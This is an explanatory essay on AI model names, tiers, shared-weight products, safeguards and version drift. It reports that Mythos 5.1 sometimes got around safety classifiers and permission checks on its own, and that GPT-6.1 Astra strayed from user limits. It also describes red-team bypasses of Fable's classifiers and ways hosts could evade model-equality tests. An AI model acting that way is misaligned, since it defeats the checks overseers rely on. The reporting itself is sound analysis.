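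Sol didn't become weaker when it lost the top position. OpenAI says that GPT-6.1 Sol nearly matches Astra on coding, computer use and professional work at a fifth of the price. At $2 and $10, it also costs less than GPT-5.6 Terra did at launch. But similar performance on commercial tasks doesn't establish similar ability in hacking or biology, which a risk label would need to cover.

Anthropic also ran out of obvious names for higher tiers. Its original tiers were Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and most readers could guess their order from the length or importance of each kind of work. Willems points out that a magnum opus leaves little room for something greater. Anthropic added a class above Opus called Mythos, which includes a safeguarded version called Fable, and Willems argues that people can no longer infer the order from the names.

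Anthropic then said that Claude Opus 5.5 matched Fable 5.1, which has the higher tier name, on most work, so the tiers overlapped. Someone judging risk can't tell from the tier names whether "most work" includes the work that Anthropic worries about.

Willems thinks OpenAI was right to separate tier from generation, but prefers plain names with an obvious order and room to add tiers at both ends. Such names would help people rank the models in a range, but next year's small model could still match this year's large one.

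### Effort settings and teams of agents

One tier name covers several levels of performance. GPT-5.6 has six effort settings, from none to max, on each of its three tiers. In *GPT-5.6*, the software developer Willison (2026) asked all 18 combinations to draw a pelican on a bicycle. The cheapest drawing, from Luna at none, cost 0.71 cents, and the most expensive, from Sol at max, cost 48.55 cents. Sol costs only five times as much as Luna for the same amount of text, so most of the 68-fold difference comes from Sol producing roughly 14 times as much text, presumably nearly all of it reasoning.

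More reasoning does not always add much skill, and a model's tier name can be a better guide to its skill than its reasoning effort. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, OpenAI reports that Sol at medium effort scored within two points of its best result and still beat Terra.

Hacking success seems to depend more on how long a model can work. When OpenAI tested Sol on ExploitGym, the model succeeded on 24.9% of the challenges with two hours per attempt and 33.7% with six. GPT-5.5 had succeeded on 15.1% with two hours, so the extra four hours improved Sol's result almost as much as the upgrade from GPT-5.5 had.

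Another setting, ultra, has four agents work on a task in parallel by default. It raised Sol's scores modestly, from 71.2% to 74.3% on SEC-Bench Pro and from 88.8% to 91.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of working through typed commands. OpenAI also published results for 16 agents on SEC-Bench Pro, and API customers can build their own teams of agents, so ultra isn't the upper limit of what people could do with Sol.

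Access to these settings doesn't follow the tier names either. At launch, free users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, could run Terra at max effort, but Ultra required a paid plan. Two people using "GPT-5.6" could have had quite different capabilities available, and the one with the lower tier might have had the higher effort setting.

For many of its tests, OpenAI publishes curves of performance against effort instead of single scores. It also warns that its results are a lower bound, because the same model could perform better with longer runs, better prompts or additional software. A single score attached to the name "Sol" would not show how performance varies with effort or that the result is a lower bound.

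### What the order gets right

Within one release, the model with the higher tier name is usually more capable. In GPT-5.6, Sol beat Terra and Terra beat Luna on every hacking test in the table and on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where they scored 58.9, 55.0 and 51.2. Someone with time to test only one GPT-5.6 model for dangerous capabilities should choose Sol.

If the top model falls short of a threshold, the models below it probably do too, which is how OpenAI ruled out Critical for Terra and Luna. But if it reaches the threshold, someone has to test the lower models, because they may or may not reach it. Terra and Luna both turned out to be High.

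Even the safer inference can fail for particular skills. OpenAI tested how well the models could do AI research, a skill it tracks because a model that improves AI systems could speed up every other risk. On a task to speed up the training of a small language model, Terra scored 14.5% and Sol 9.7%. Terra also scored slightly higher, 51.5% to 50.3%, on improving an existing model through post-training. OpenAI found all three models below High in this area, so the reversed order didn't affect their levels. But if a threshold had fallen between Terra's and Sol's scores, testing only the flagship would have missed that Terra exceeded it.

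Tier names are a poor guide to how a model behaves when it works by itself. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* reports OpenAI's figures for a safety stress test in which models operate a computer. GPT-6 Sol failed 17.4% of the time, GPT-6.1 Sol 4.3% and GPT-6 Astra 2.4%. Astra, the most capable of the three, failed least often, and the failure rates of the two Sol models differed by a factor of about four.

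Higher tiers are not necessarily safer. OpenAI also built GPT-6.1 Astra, which was better than its predecessor at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI cancelled Astra's public release over this problem, one day before it launched GPT-6.1 Sol.

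## One set of weights sold under two names

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched on 9 June 2026, are one model with two sets of safeguards, whereas Sol, Terra and Luna are three different models with the same risk level. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair describes them as two configurations with the same underlying weights. On 1 September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which also share one set of weights.

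Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards against misuse in areas such as hacking and biology. Mythos lacks some of those safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to users it has vetted. The first of these users were members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software.

Anthropic explains in a footnote to its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that it gave the two models different names because their safeguards differ. It took "Fable" from the Latin *fabula*, which it describes as akin to the Greek *mythos*. Both June models cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

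### What happens to a request

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 pair describes how Fable 5.1 handles cybersecurity requests:

1. A probe, which is a detector that reads the model's internal calculations, screens all traffic. It passes on anything that appears related to cybersecurity.
2. A classifier, in this case a separate language model, examines whatever the probe passes on. The two results together determine whether the system blocks the conversation.
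3. If the system blocks it, a fallback model usually answers instead. This is a second, usually less capable model, and for cybersecurity it is Claude Opus 4.8.

Whether users learn which model answered depends on how they access Fable 5. Under rules Anthropic set out in June, its web, desktop and mobile apps fall back automatically and show which model answered. The API, by default, blocks the request and returns a reason instead of falling back. Programmers can then send the request to another model themselves, or they can turn on automatic fallback, in which case the response records the switch. Someone using another company's app built on the API will therefore know that Opus answered only if that company tells them.

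Besides hacking, Fable 5's classifiers react to biology and chemistry, attempts to copy Claude's abilities by training another model on its answers, and work on building frontier AI models. In June, all of these requests fell back to Opus 4.8. By September, Anthropic was testing Fable 5.1 with Opus 4.8 as the fallback for cybersecurity and Opus 5 as the fallback for biology and AI development, so a user of "Fable 5.1" could get answers from three different models.

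Anthropic didn't originally plan to tell users about every restriction. The first version of the June *System Card* said that the safeguard on frontier AI development would limit Claude's effectiveness without being visible to the user. AI researchers objected strongly. Fortune (2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling the hidden loss of access "appalling". On 11 June, two days after the launch, Anthropic changed the system card to describe a safeguard that, like the others, falls back to an Opus model.

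In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions had no fallback, and the company says Fable performed effectively the same as Mythos 5 in those sessions. That average is a poor guide for specialists. Someone who uses Fable for spreadsheets may never see a fallback, but a biologist would have seen many in June, when Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus, including harmless ones.

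Fable 5.1 also moved the boundary by letting all users search source code for security flaws, which helps people defend their own software. It still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, which Anthropic considers more common among attackers. Its classifiers interrupt defensive work less than Fable 5's did, but more than those of Opus 5, the model in the tier below.

### What the tests measured

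Anthropic ran its cybersecurity tests on Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off. In one test, the model had to turn crashes in an old version of Firefox into working attacks. The test setup lacked some of the defences a real browser would have. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Opus 5. On ExploitBench, which tests attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, GPT-5.6 Sol completed about 12 of 16 steps. Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.8 steps in a single uninterrupted attempt.

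Anthropic published no such scores for Fable 5.1. It explains that the classifiers "consistently fire across all tested cyber capability evaluations", so the fallback model handles the tasks and the results are nearly identical to those of Opus 4.8. It gives no exact percentage. It concludes that Fable 5.1 gives an attacker no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 does.

That conclusion holds only if the classifiers withstand people who are trying to get past them. Several outside groups tested this for Fable 5.1:

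| Tester | Amount of testing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and over 6,500 requests | No complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone; four with the help of a second, weaker model |
| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 prompts | Nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon |
| Gray Swan | 24 coding scenarios and 200 questions | No working attacks; useful answers to two questions, both with legitimate uses too |

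Anthropic argues that in the four Trajectory Labs cases, weaker models could have done about as well without Fable's help. It also says it has found no evidence of a jailbreak in its most severe category. These results are encouraging, but a few days of testing can't rule out a method that takes months to find. Anthropic itself says defeating the safeguards is extremely difficult but not impossible.

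Outside cybersecurity, the two names mostly share one score. In Anthropic's summary table of capability tests, only Terminal-Bench 4.0 has separate figures. It consists of 66 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands, many of them in science and engineering:

| Model | Score |
|---|---:|
| Mythos 5.1 | 60.9% |
| Fable 5.1 | 55.8% |
| Opus 5 | 52.3% |
| Fable 5 | 42.0% |

Anthropic does not explain the 5.1-point gap it reports between Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1. TechSpot (2026) noted that Mythos 5.1 got its score "under its more permissive safety settings", and the safeguards are the likely cause because the weights are the same. The test includes computational biology, which could trigger Fable's biology classifier. The gap equals between three and four of the 66 tasks, so the classifiers would have to interrupt only a few tasks to produce it.

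Chance could also explain the gap. Anthropic gives standard errors of 1.6 to 2 points for each score. If the errors are independent, the gap is about twice the standard error of the difference, so chance is unlikely but possible. The June pair differed in the same direction (45% for Mythos 5 and 42% for Fable 5), which slightly strengthens the case that the safeguards explain the gap.

Anthropic also tested how the safeguards affect alignment, meaning how well a model's behavior matches its developer's intentions. In its automated audit, other AI models put the tested model through scenarios that might lead it to misbehave. Anthropic ran about 720 investigations on Fable 5.1 with all its classifiers and a fallback to the Opus models, and about 720 on Mythos 5.1 with no fallback and every classifier except the cybersecurity ones.

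Fable 5.1 scored slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 on several measures. Anthropic says that when Fable falls back to a less aligned model, that model's actions lower the overall score. The less aligned model is probably Opus 4.8, since Opus 5 did slightly better than Mythos 5.1 on the main version of the audit. Mythos 5.1 was slightly more willing to help with forbidden hacking, which Anthropic attributes to its missing classifiers.

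Fable's slightly worse score does not make it the more dangerous product. As Anthropic points out, the fallback model is less able to help someone do serious harm, and at scores this low the audit mostly measures willingness to give slight help. But a safeguard against misuse can make a system's behavior slightly worse, and testing Mythos 5.1 alone could not have shown this.

### What a reader can learn from each name

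The names are informative about access and safeguards, and completely uninformative about the underlying capability:

| | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Anyone | Vetted people and organisations |
| Safeguards in cybersecurity and biology | Strict | Looser, depending on the user |
| What the weights can do | Same | Same |
| Harm if someone stole the weights | Same | Same |

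Anyone who stole the weights would get the same model whichever name it was sold under. The classifiers are separate systems, so the thief would not get them by copying the weights. The only remaining safeguard would be the refusals that Anthropic trained into the model, which people can get past. In June, Anthropic judged that a highly capable state attacker who made a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of accessing Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It added that it did not believe such attackers were prioritising this.

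Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found cases in which the model, working on its own, got around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a task. These cases occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. Fable 5.1 has the same weights, so it presumably has the same tendency whenever it is the model answering.

Residual risk differs between the two products, but their names don't show which has more. Mythos users have fewer restrictions, but Anthropic has checked who they are. Fable users face strict classifiers, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. A single way around Fable's safeguards could be open to far more people than have access to Mythos.

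### The withdrawal of Fable 5

The US government acted on that concern three days after the launch. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control order that barred foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. To comply, Anthropic shut off both models for every customer. Its other models stayed available.

Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the Trump administration objected to Fable's safeguards because it feared hostile users could get past them. According to the Miami Herald (2026), the order followed a report from researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's largest outside investor, who went to the Commerce Department rather than to Anthropic. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit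 one.

Anthropic disagreed with the order. It said that the government's letter gave no specifics, that the flaws shown in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same work. It argued that a narrow bypass like this did not justify recalling a product, and that the same standard would stop nearly every release by any leading developer. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

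Anthropic judged the bypass by what it had produced, which was no more than weaker models could offer. But the government had reason to worry about what else might get through, since the weights behind Fable can do much more than the demonstration showed. Anthropic had said at launch that completely preventing broad jailbreaks was probably impossible, and that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. Still, a bypass that produces only minor findings is weak evidence that a broad one exists. Without the government's technical reasoning, it's hard to judge whether the order was proportionate.

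Mythos came back first, in late June, when the government allowed Anthropic to release it to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, Bove reports. Fable remained unavailable. This makes sense as a decision about access, since the government restored Mythos, the less restricted product, to users it trusted and kept Fable, the more restricted one, from everybody else. Capability alone can't explain the decision, because both products have the same weights.

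To restore access to Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique in the Amazon report, and says it does so in over 99% of cases. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, nearly 19 days after the shutdown. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, Anthropic maintained that the technique had exposed no hacking ability unique to Mythos-level models.

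The product kept the name Fable 5 through three versions in its first month, one with the original safeguards, one with the changed rule on AI development, and one with the new classifier.

### Are two names better than one?

Two names make the difference in safeguards visible. A reader who sees that "Mythos 5.1" scored 60.9% on a test can tell that the product on general sale might not score the same. A company can let its staff use Fable but not Mythos. During the shutdown, "Mythos is back for some organisations and Fable is not" was a clear statement of who could use what. With only one name, each of these statements would need an explanation of the safeguards.

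The main drawback is that a buyer may think Fable is a weaker model than Mythos, because Anthropic's other names, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, refer to different models in ascending order of capability. Sellers' descriptions can add to the confusion. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, describes Mythos 5.1 as the same underlying model as Fable 5.1 "with its full cyber and bio capabilities retained". A reader could easily conclude that Anthropic had removed those capabilities from Fable, when it had only put classifiers in front of them.

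Buyers who take Fable for a smaller model than Mythos are making a fairly harmless mistake, since Fable performs like Mythos on most office and coding work. They are sometimes half right, because Fable is less useful to a security researcher whose requests keep going to Opus 4.8. The identical prices are a clue that the two aren't separate tiers. The mistake is more serious for someone assessing risk, such as an insurer or regulator, who would underestimate what a thief could do with Fable's weights and what a user could do after getting past the classifiers.

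Anthropic could reduce the confusion by showing in both names that the weights are shared, for example with a common model name followed by the access level. Currently, the matching numbers are the only sign that the two products share weights. That sign is easy to misread, because Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 also have matching numbers but are different models.

### One name for several levels of access

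OpenAI uses one name for GPT-6 Astra, although users get different levels of access to its hacking abilities. OpenAI said in its September announcement that the public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. A small group of testers can use the model's full cyber capabilities. OpenAI plans to extend access and offer looser cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

This avoids the main problem with Fable, since nobody would think the public version of Astra is a smaller model. But the name doesn't show the user's level of access. A news report that "GPT-6 Astra" had helped with an attack could mean that a member of the public had defeated the safeguards, or that a vetted tester had misused abilities OpenAI had deliberately given them. These failures need different remedies. A test score for "Astra" is ambiguous in the same way unless OpenAI states which safeguards were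 on.

The contrast with Anthropic is smaller than it looks, because the name Mythos also covers several levels of access. In June, Anthropic planned to give security partners a version without the cybersecurity safeguards, and biology researchers a version that lacks the biology and chemistry safeguards but keeps the cybersecurity ones. Its announcement does not name the biology version consistently. One passage calls it "Fable 5" with safeguards removed, and another calls it Mythos 5.

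People whom Anthropic has not vetted for direct access to Mythos 5.1 can also use the model under a third name, Claude Security. This tool scans a company's code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review, and Anthropic offers it to every customer on its Enterprise plan. The risk is presumably much lower than with direct access, because these customers can't give the model whatever instructions they like.

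## Whether a name still refers to the model that was tested

A system card helps people judge a model only if the model's name still refers to the system the developer tested. That can change quickly. Claude Fable 5 went through three versions in its first month, all under the same name.

### How the system behind a name changes

The simplest change is new weights. When a developer points an alias to a newer snapshot, every program that uses the alias gets a different model.

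Other changes don't alter the weights. A hosted model usually has a system prompt, a set of instructions that the provider adds to each conversation and users don't normally see. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which users of X got a version of xAI's Grok with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

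Developers can also retrain a classifier or change the rules that route requests between models. Some changes are accidental. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone noticed and affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak.

A provider can save money by compressing a model, which means storing each weight with fewer digits. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared five open-weight models with compressed copies on four standard tests, and most scores barely changed. Llama 3 70B dropped from 78.2% to 77.8% on a test of general knowledge, but the much smaller Llama 3 8B dropped from 20.4% to 15.2% on a maths test. None of the tests covered refusals of dangerous requests, so the effect on risk is unclear.

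A model with the same name can also have different content filters and end dates depending on which company offers it. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own API does not have that filter. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's listing for the model ran until 10 September, 143 days later.

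### deepseek-chat and GPT-5.6 Sol

DeepSeek has offered models under the name `deepseek-chat` through its API since May 2024. Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases under that name in 19 months. A safety test of `deepseek-chat` from the summer of 2024 would therefore apply to a model the name no longer refers to.

Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change that materially affects users' experience and that the provider doesn't publicly disclose. By that definition, the ten releases were not silent, because DeepSeek listed them in its release notes. A programmer could have worked out which model was answering on a given date from the notes, but not from the name alone.

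OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-5.6. On 6 August 2026, it put new versions of Sol and Luna into ChatGPT but kept the July versions in two other products, Codex and ChatGPT Work. A subscriber could therefore use two different versions of GPT-5.6 Sol on the same day. OpenAI published a separate system card for the new versions and used the names "GPT-5.6 Sol (August)" and "GPT-5.6 Sol (July)" to tell the two versions of Sol apart.

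The August versions kept the July risk levels. The scores OpenAI gives for both versions of Sol are close. For example, Sol responded safely to prompts about severe biological harm 94.3% of the time in July and 95.4% in August. Someone who confused the two versions would not have misjudged the risk by much.

The evidence for the August versions is thinner. OpenAI ran its cybersecurity tests on "near-final, representative checkpoints", which are versions saved shortly before training ended. It says it added no training to improve hacking ability after that. It also skipped the tests of AI research ability because Sol's general capabilities were similar to those of the July version. Both decisions seem reasonable, but they mean that the cybersecurity results in the August card come from versions OpenAI never released, and that the conclusion about AI research ability relies on Sol's similarity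 to the July version.

Bigger differences can build up under one name. The same card has scores for three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant, the model that the August versions replaced in ChatGPT. The table gives the share of responses to difficult prompts that stayed within OpenAI's rules, with no external filters:

| Type of prompt | Original | May update | June update |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gore | 60.4% | 79.7% | 82.7% |
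| Self-harm | 84.4% | 87.5% | 93.7% |
| Violent crime | 91.3% | 95.9% | 96.7% |
| Hate | 100% | 100% | 96.5% |

The rate of rule-breaking responses about gore fell by more than half between the original and the June update, which shows how much a model's refusals can change while its name stays the same. This result concerns ordinary content rules, not hacking or weapons. OpenAI also warns that its cards compare new models with the latest versions of older ones, so an old model's score may differ from the one published at launch.

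### The Silent Updates Scorecard

DeepSeek and OpenAI disclosed these changes. In a study from August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall examined how much developers disclose in general, and whether an outsider could use the disclosures to connect a safety test to the model now in use. The study covers nine developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts, which are services that run other companies' models.

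The scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, release notes, retirement policies and safety tests. One person scored the developers using public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded a source and a quotation for each score. The second author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores. When every developer got zero on a question, the researchers searched for a counterexample.

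The average score was 16.4 out of 37. OpenAI came first with 23 points and Meta last with 8. The totals are hard to interpret, because they mix very different things. A developer earns points for giving long notice before it retires a model, for instance, which is useful to customers but doesn't help anyone verify a safety test. The answers to individual questions are more informative:

| What the developer does | How many do it |
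|---|---:|
| Offers model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes safety results as numbers | 7 of 9 |
| Documents a way to stay on one exact snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| Publishes a table of which snapshot each alias refers to | 2 of 9 |
| Points out safety-related changes in its release notes | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact snapshot it tested | 1 of 9 |
| Lets an outsider confirm that the model in use is the tested one | 0 of 9 |
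| Says which snapshot its chatbot is using | 0 of 7 |

(Two of the nine have no comparable chatbot.)

Most of these developers test their models and publish the results, but they don't identify the tested models precisely enough. GPT-5 is the study's main example. OpenAI's system card gives detailed safety scores for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`. Neither label appears among the dated snapshots in the API, which have names such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. The card is from the same month as that snapshot, but nothing in it links the snapshot to either tested model.

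Anthropic is the only developer that names the snapshot it tested, but it only partly meets the standard. Its card for Claude Opus 4.7 says that the tests used the final released snapshot. But for some dangerous capabilities, Anthropic reports the highest score from several internal versions, including some with safeguards removed. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but it means that some of the scores are for versions that customers can't use.

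The "0 of 9" result uses a very strict standard, which a developer can meet only by giving outsiders an independent way to check a model's name. When a program calls a model, the API's response usually includes the name, but Abraham and Bucknall don't count this as confirmation because the developer supplies it. The result therefore means that outsiders can't verify these names, but it isn't evidence that any of them are false.

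The study has several other limits:

- It measures disclosure, so it can't tell us how often silent updates happen.
- A second person checked the evidence but didn't score the developers independently, so we don't know how far two raters would agree.
- A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence. Meta's API was partly behind a waiting list, which makes its low score less certain than the others.
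- The paper contradicts itself on how many developers document changes in behaviour between versions. It says four in one place and three in another.
- The researchers accessed many of the documents in May 2026, and developers may have improved their disclosures since then.

OpenAI's August card suggests that the main gap remains. "GPT-5.6 Sol (August)" is clearer than "GPT-5.6 Sol", but a programmer still couldn't type it to get that exact version.

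### Snapshots, tables and hashes

A dated snapshot name is the simplest remedy. If a system card names `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, a programmer who calls the model by that name should get the same weights. But outsiders have to trust the developer on this, and the name doesn't cover classifiers or system prompts.

A public table that maps aliases to snapshots lets people who use a name like `gpt-5` look up which snapshot it refers to today and then find the tests for that snapshot. The table needs a dated history to be useful for past events. If someone used `deepseek-chat` in an attack in March, an investigator in October needs to know which snapshot the name referred to at the time. As with a dated snapshot, users have only the developer's word that the table is accurate.

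A content hash identifies a model more exactly than a date, because it changes if even one weight changes. A developer could change the file and leave the date the same by mistake. Replicate, one of the seven hosts in the study, already identifies each deployed model by a content hash and keeps old versions available, so a tester can record the hash and others can later request the same version. Abraham and Bucknall take Replicate's system as proof that the idea is practical.

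They also say that a matching hash would let the tester verify that the served model is bit-for-bit identical to the tested one. This goes slightly too far, because customers of a hosted model can't compute the hash themselves, and the host could report the tested model's hash while running a different model. A hash also covers only the files used to compute it, not a filter running elsewhere. Because even a trivial change produces a completely new hash, two different hashes don't show whether the models behave differently.

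Special hardware could let customers verify which model a host is running instead of taking the host's word for it. Some recent processors can run a program in a protected area and produce a signed statement of exactly which code and data they loaded. A customer could compare this with a published hash of the tested weights. Cai and colleagues tried this with a small Llama model on one Nvidia chip. Total output fell by about 3% when the chip was handling 64 requests at once and by about 15% with a single request. The method requires providers to adopt the hardware and publish the hashes, and customers still have to trust the chip's manufacturer. It also proves only which system is running, not that the system was tested properly.

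### Comparing a model's answers with a reference

Outsiders can do some checking without the provider's help. If they have answers from the genuine model, they can test whether a hosted model's answers are similar. They have to compare many answers because language models generate text partly at random.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that works like this:

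1. Send the same prompts to the genuine model and to the host, several times each.
2. Compare the answers in pairs, counting the positions at which both have the same token.
3. Calculate the average agreement between two genuine answers (G), between two answers from the host (H), and between one of each (M).
4. Combine them into a distance, G + H − 2M.

Suppose two genuine answers agree in 12 positions on average, and so do two answers from the host. If a genuine answer and a host's answer also agree in 12 on average, the distance is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If they agree in only 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To check whether chance could explain that difference, the tester can shuffle all the answers into two random piles, measure the distance between the piles, and repeat this many times. If the shuffled piles almost never produce a distance of 6 or more, the host is probably serving something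 different.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used the test on 31 combinations of host and Llama model, for less than a dollar each. Eleven gave different answers from the weights that Meta had released. One host's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. A large difference doesn't prove that the host had swapped in another model, because compression, a hidden watermark or wrongly implemented settings can also change the answers.

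Two later studies found that tests of this kind are easy to defeat. A host could use a cheaper model for only some requests. Cai and colleagues found that the test did no better than chance when 20% of the answers came from a compressed model. They also point out that a host could recognise the test prompts and use the genuine model for those.

The other problem is that honest hosts also produce different text, because they choose their own settings for randomness and repetition. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, adjusted earlier tests, including a version of the one by Gao and colleagues, to tolerate these differences. With 200 requests, the adjusted tests never detected a host that answered 10% of requests with another model.

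The company's own method uses the genuine weights to calculate how surprising each answer would be if the genuine model had written it. A host's settings tend to make all of its answers more or less surprising together, so the method corrects for that shift, then counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising. On 26 honest hosted models, it raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of simulated checks. It caught 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 situations.

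In one of the failures, the substitute was the previous release of the same Qwen model, running on the developer's own platform with ordinary settings, and the method caught essentially none of the 10% substitutions. It caught another provider's copy of that release 69% of the time. An older version under a newer name may be the hardest substitution to detect.

These methods also need the genuine weights, which outsiders don't have for GPT or Claude. Outsiders can still compare a reseller's answers with those from the developer's own API. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) did this for unofficial services and found that one service's "GPT-5" gave detectably different answers from the official model on maths and science questions. The study cautions that passing the test would not certify a service, because the test covers only the prompts tried. The test also can't show whether the official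 API is serving the model described in the system card.

An outsider can check whether the model behind an official API has changed by comparing its outputs over time. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities that each model gave to possible next tokens, which some APIs report. In laboratory trials, this method could detect a single step of additional training. At GPT-4.1's prices, an hourly check would cost about 14 cents a year. The researchers found 11 likely changes among 71 models hosted by Chutes and 9 among 14 hosted by Fireworks. But only 23% of the models they could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, reported these probabilities.

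Their 2026 study avoids that requirement by looking for prompts where two next tokens are almost equally likely. At the lowest randomness setting, a model normally picks the most likely token every time, and a small change in the weights doesn't affect the choice. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change can determine which one the model picks. Chauvin and colleagues found such prompts by sending each random text three times and keeping those that got more than one answer. They tried the method on 131 hosted models and found suitable prompts for most of them.

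Both methods can show that something has changed since the first measurement, but not what changed or whether it affects risk. New weights, a new system prompt and new hardware can look the same. The measurements can be connected to a system card only if someone takes the first one from the tested version at the time of the safety tests. Judging by their public documents, none of the nine developers offers such a measurement.

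These checks could also miss the changes that matter most for misuse. A classifier that reacts only to hacking requests would probably ignore the letter "x", so a developer could loosen the classifier without affecting the results. Testing it directly requires sending dangerous-looking requests, which could get the tester's account suspended. Even harmless comparisons may be prohibited. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause about competing products, and press reports at the time listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

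## The risk levels that developers assign

Developers also give their models labels that describe danger directly, such as OpenAI's High and Critical. A risk level should be more informative than a name like "Sol", because the developer defines the level and tests the model against it. In December 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the policies behind such levels in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The paper lists twelve companies with published policies, nine of which set capability thresholds.

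### How a developer arrives at a level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the process in detail:

1. **Choose a harm.** OpenAI tracks abilities that could cause "severe harm", which means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or doing hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The harm must be plausible, measurable and either immediate or impossible to repair. It must also be new, in the sense that people couldn't cause it in the same way with the tools of about 2021.
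2. **Define a capability threshold.** OpenAI describes in words what a model would have to be able to do, or help someone do, to raise the risk of that harm.
3. **Test the model.** Each automated test has a score, set in advance, that suggests the model may have reached the threshold. OpenAI can add slower checks, such as laboratory studies and reviews by outside experts.
4. **Judge the results.** A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the model has reached the threshold. It considers the test scores along with other evidence, including how reliable the tests are.
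5. **Attach safeguards.** The level determines which protections the model needs. The advisory group recommends whether they are good enough, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

The threshold in step 2 and the tests in step 3 are only loosely connected. OpenAI can't ask a novice to build a biological weapon with a model's help, so it relies on tests of laboratory knowledge.

### The definitions side by side

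OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains the two levels in general terms. High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability could open up unprecedented ones. The framework defines both levels for each area:

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat from start to finish without human help |
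| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

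A model at High needs safeguards before OpenAI releases it, and a model at Critical also needs them during development.

Anthropic used to be known for its AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. GovAI, a research organisation, explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the levels were the protections a model required, although people often read "ASL-3" as a grade of how dangerous a model was. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, a model well below the capability thresholds needed only the ASL-2 protections, while one that had passed a threshold needed ASL-3 protections.

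Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) centres on a safety roadmap and regular Risk Reports, and covers the ASLs in an appendix called "Notes on ASLs". Version 3.4, which Anthropic adopted in July, still covers them in an appendix.

Anthropic now uses two capability thresholds for biology and chemistry. CB-1 concerns help with known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with novel ones. They resemble version 2.2's CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 thresholds, which also covered radiological and nuclear weapons.

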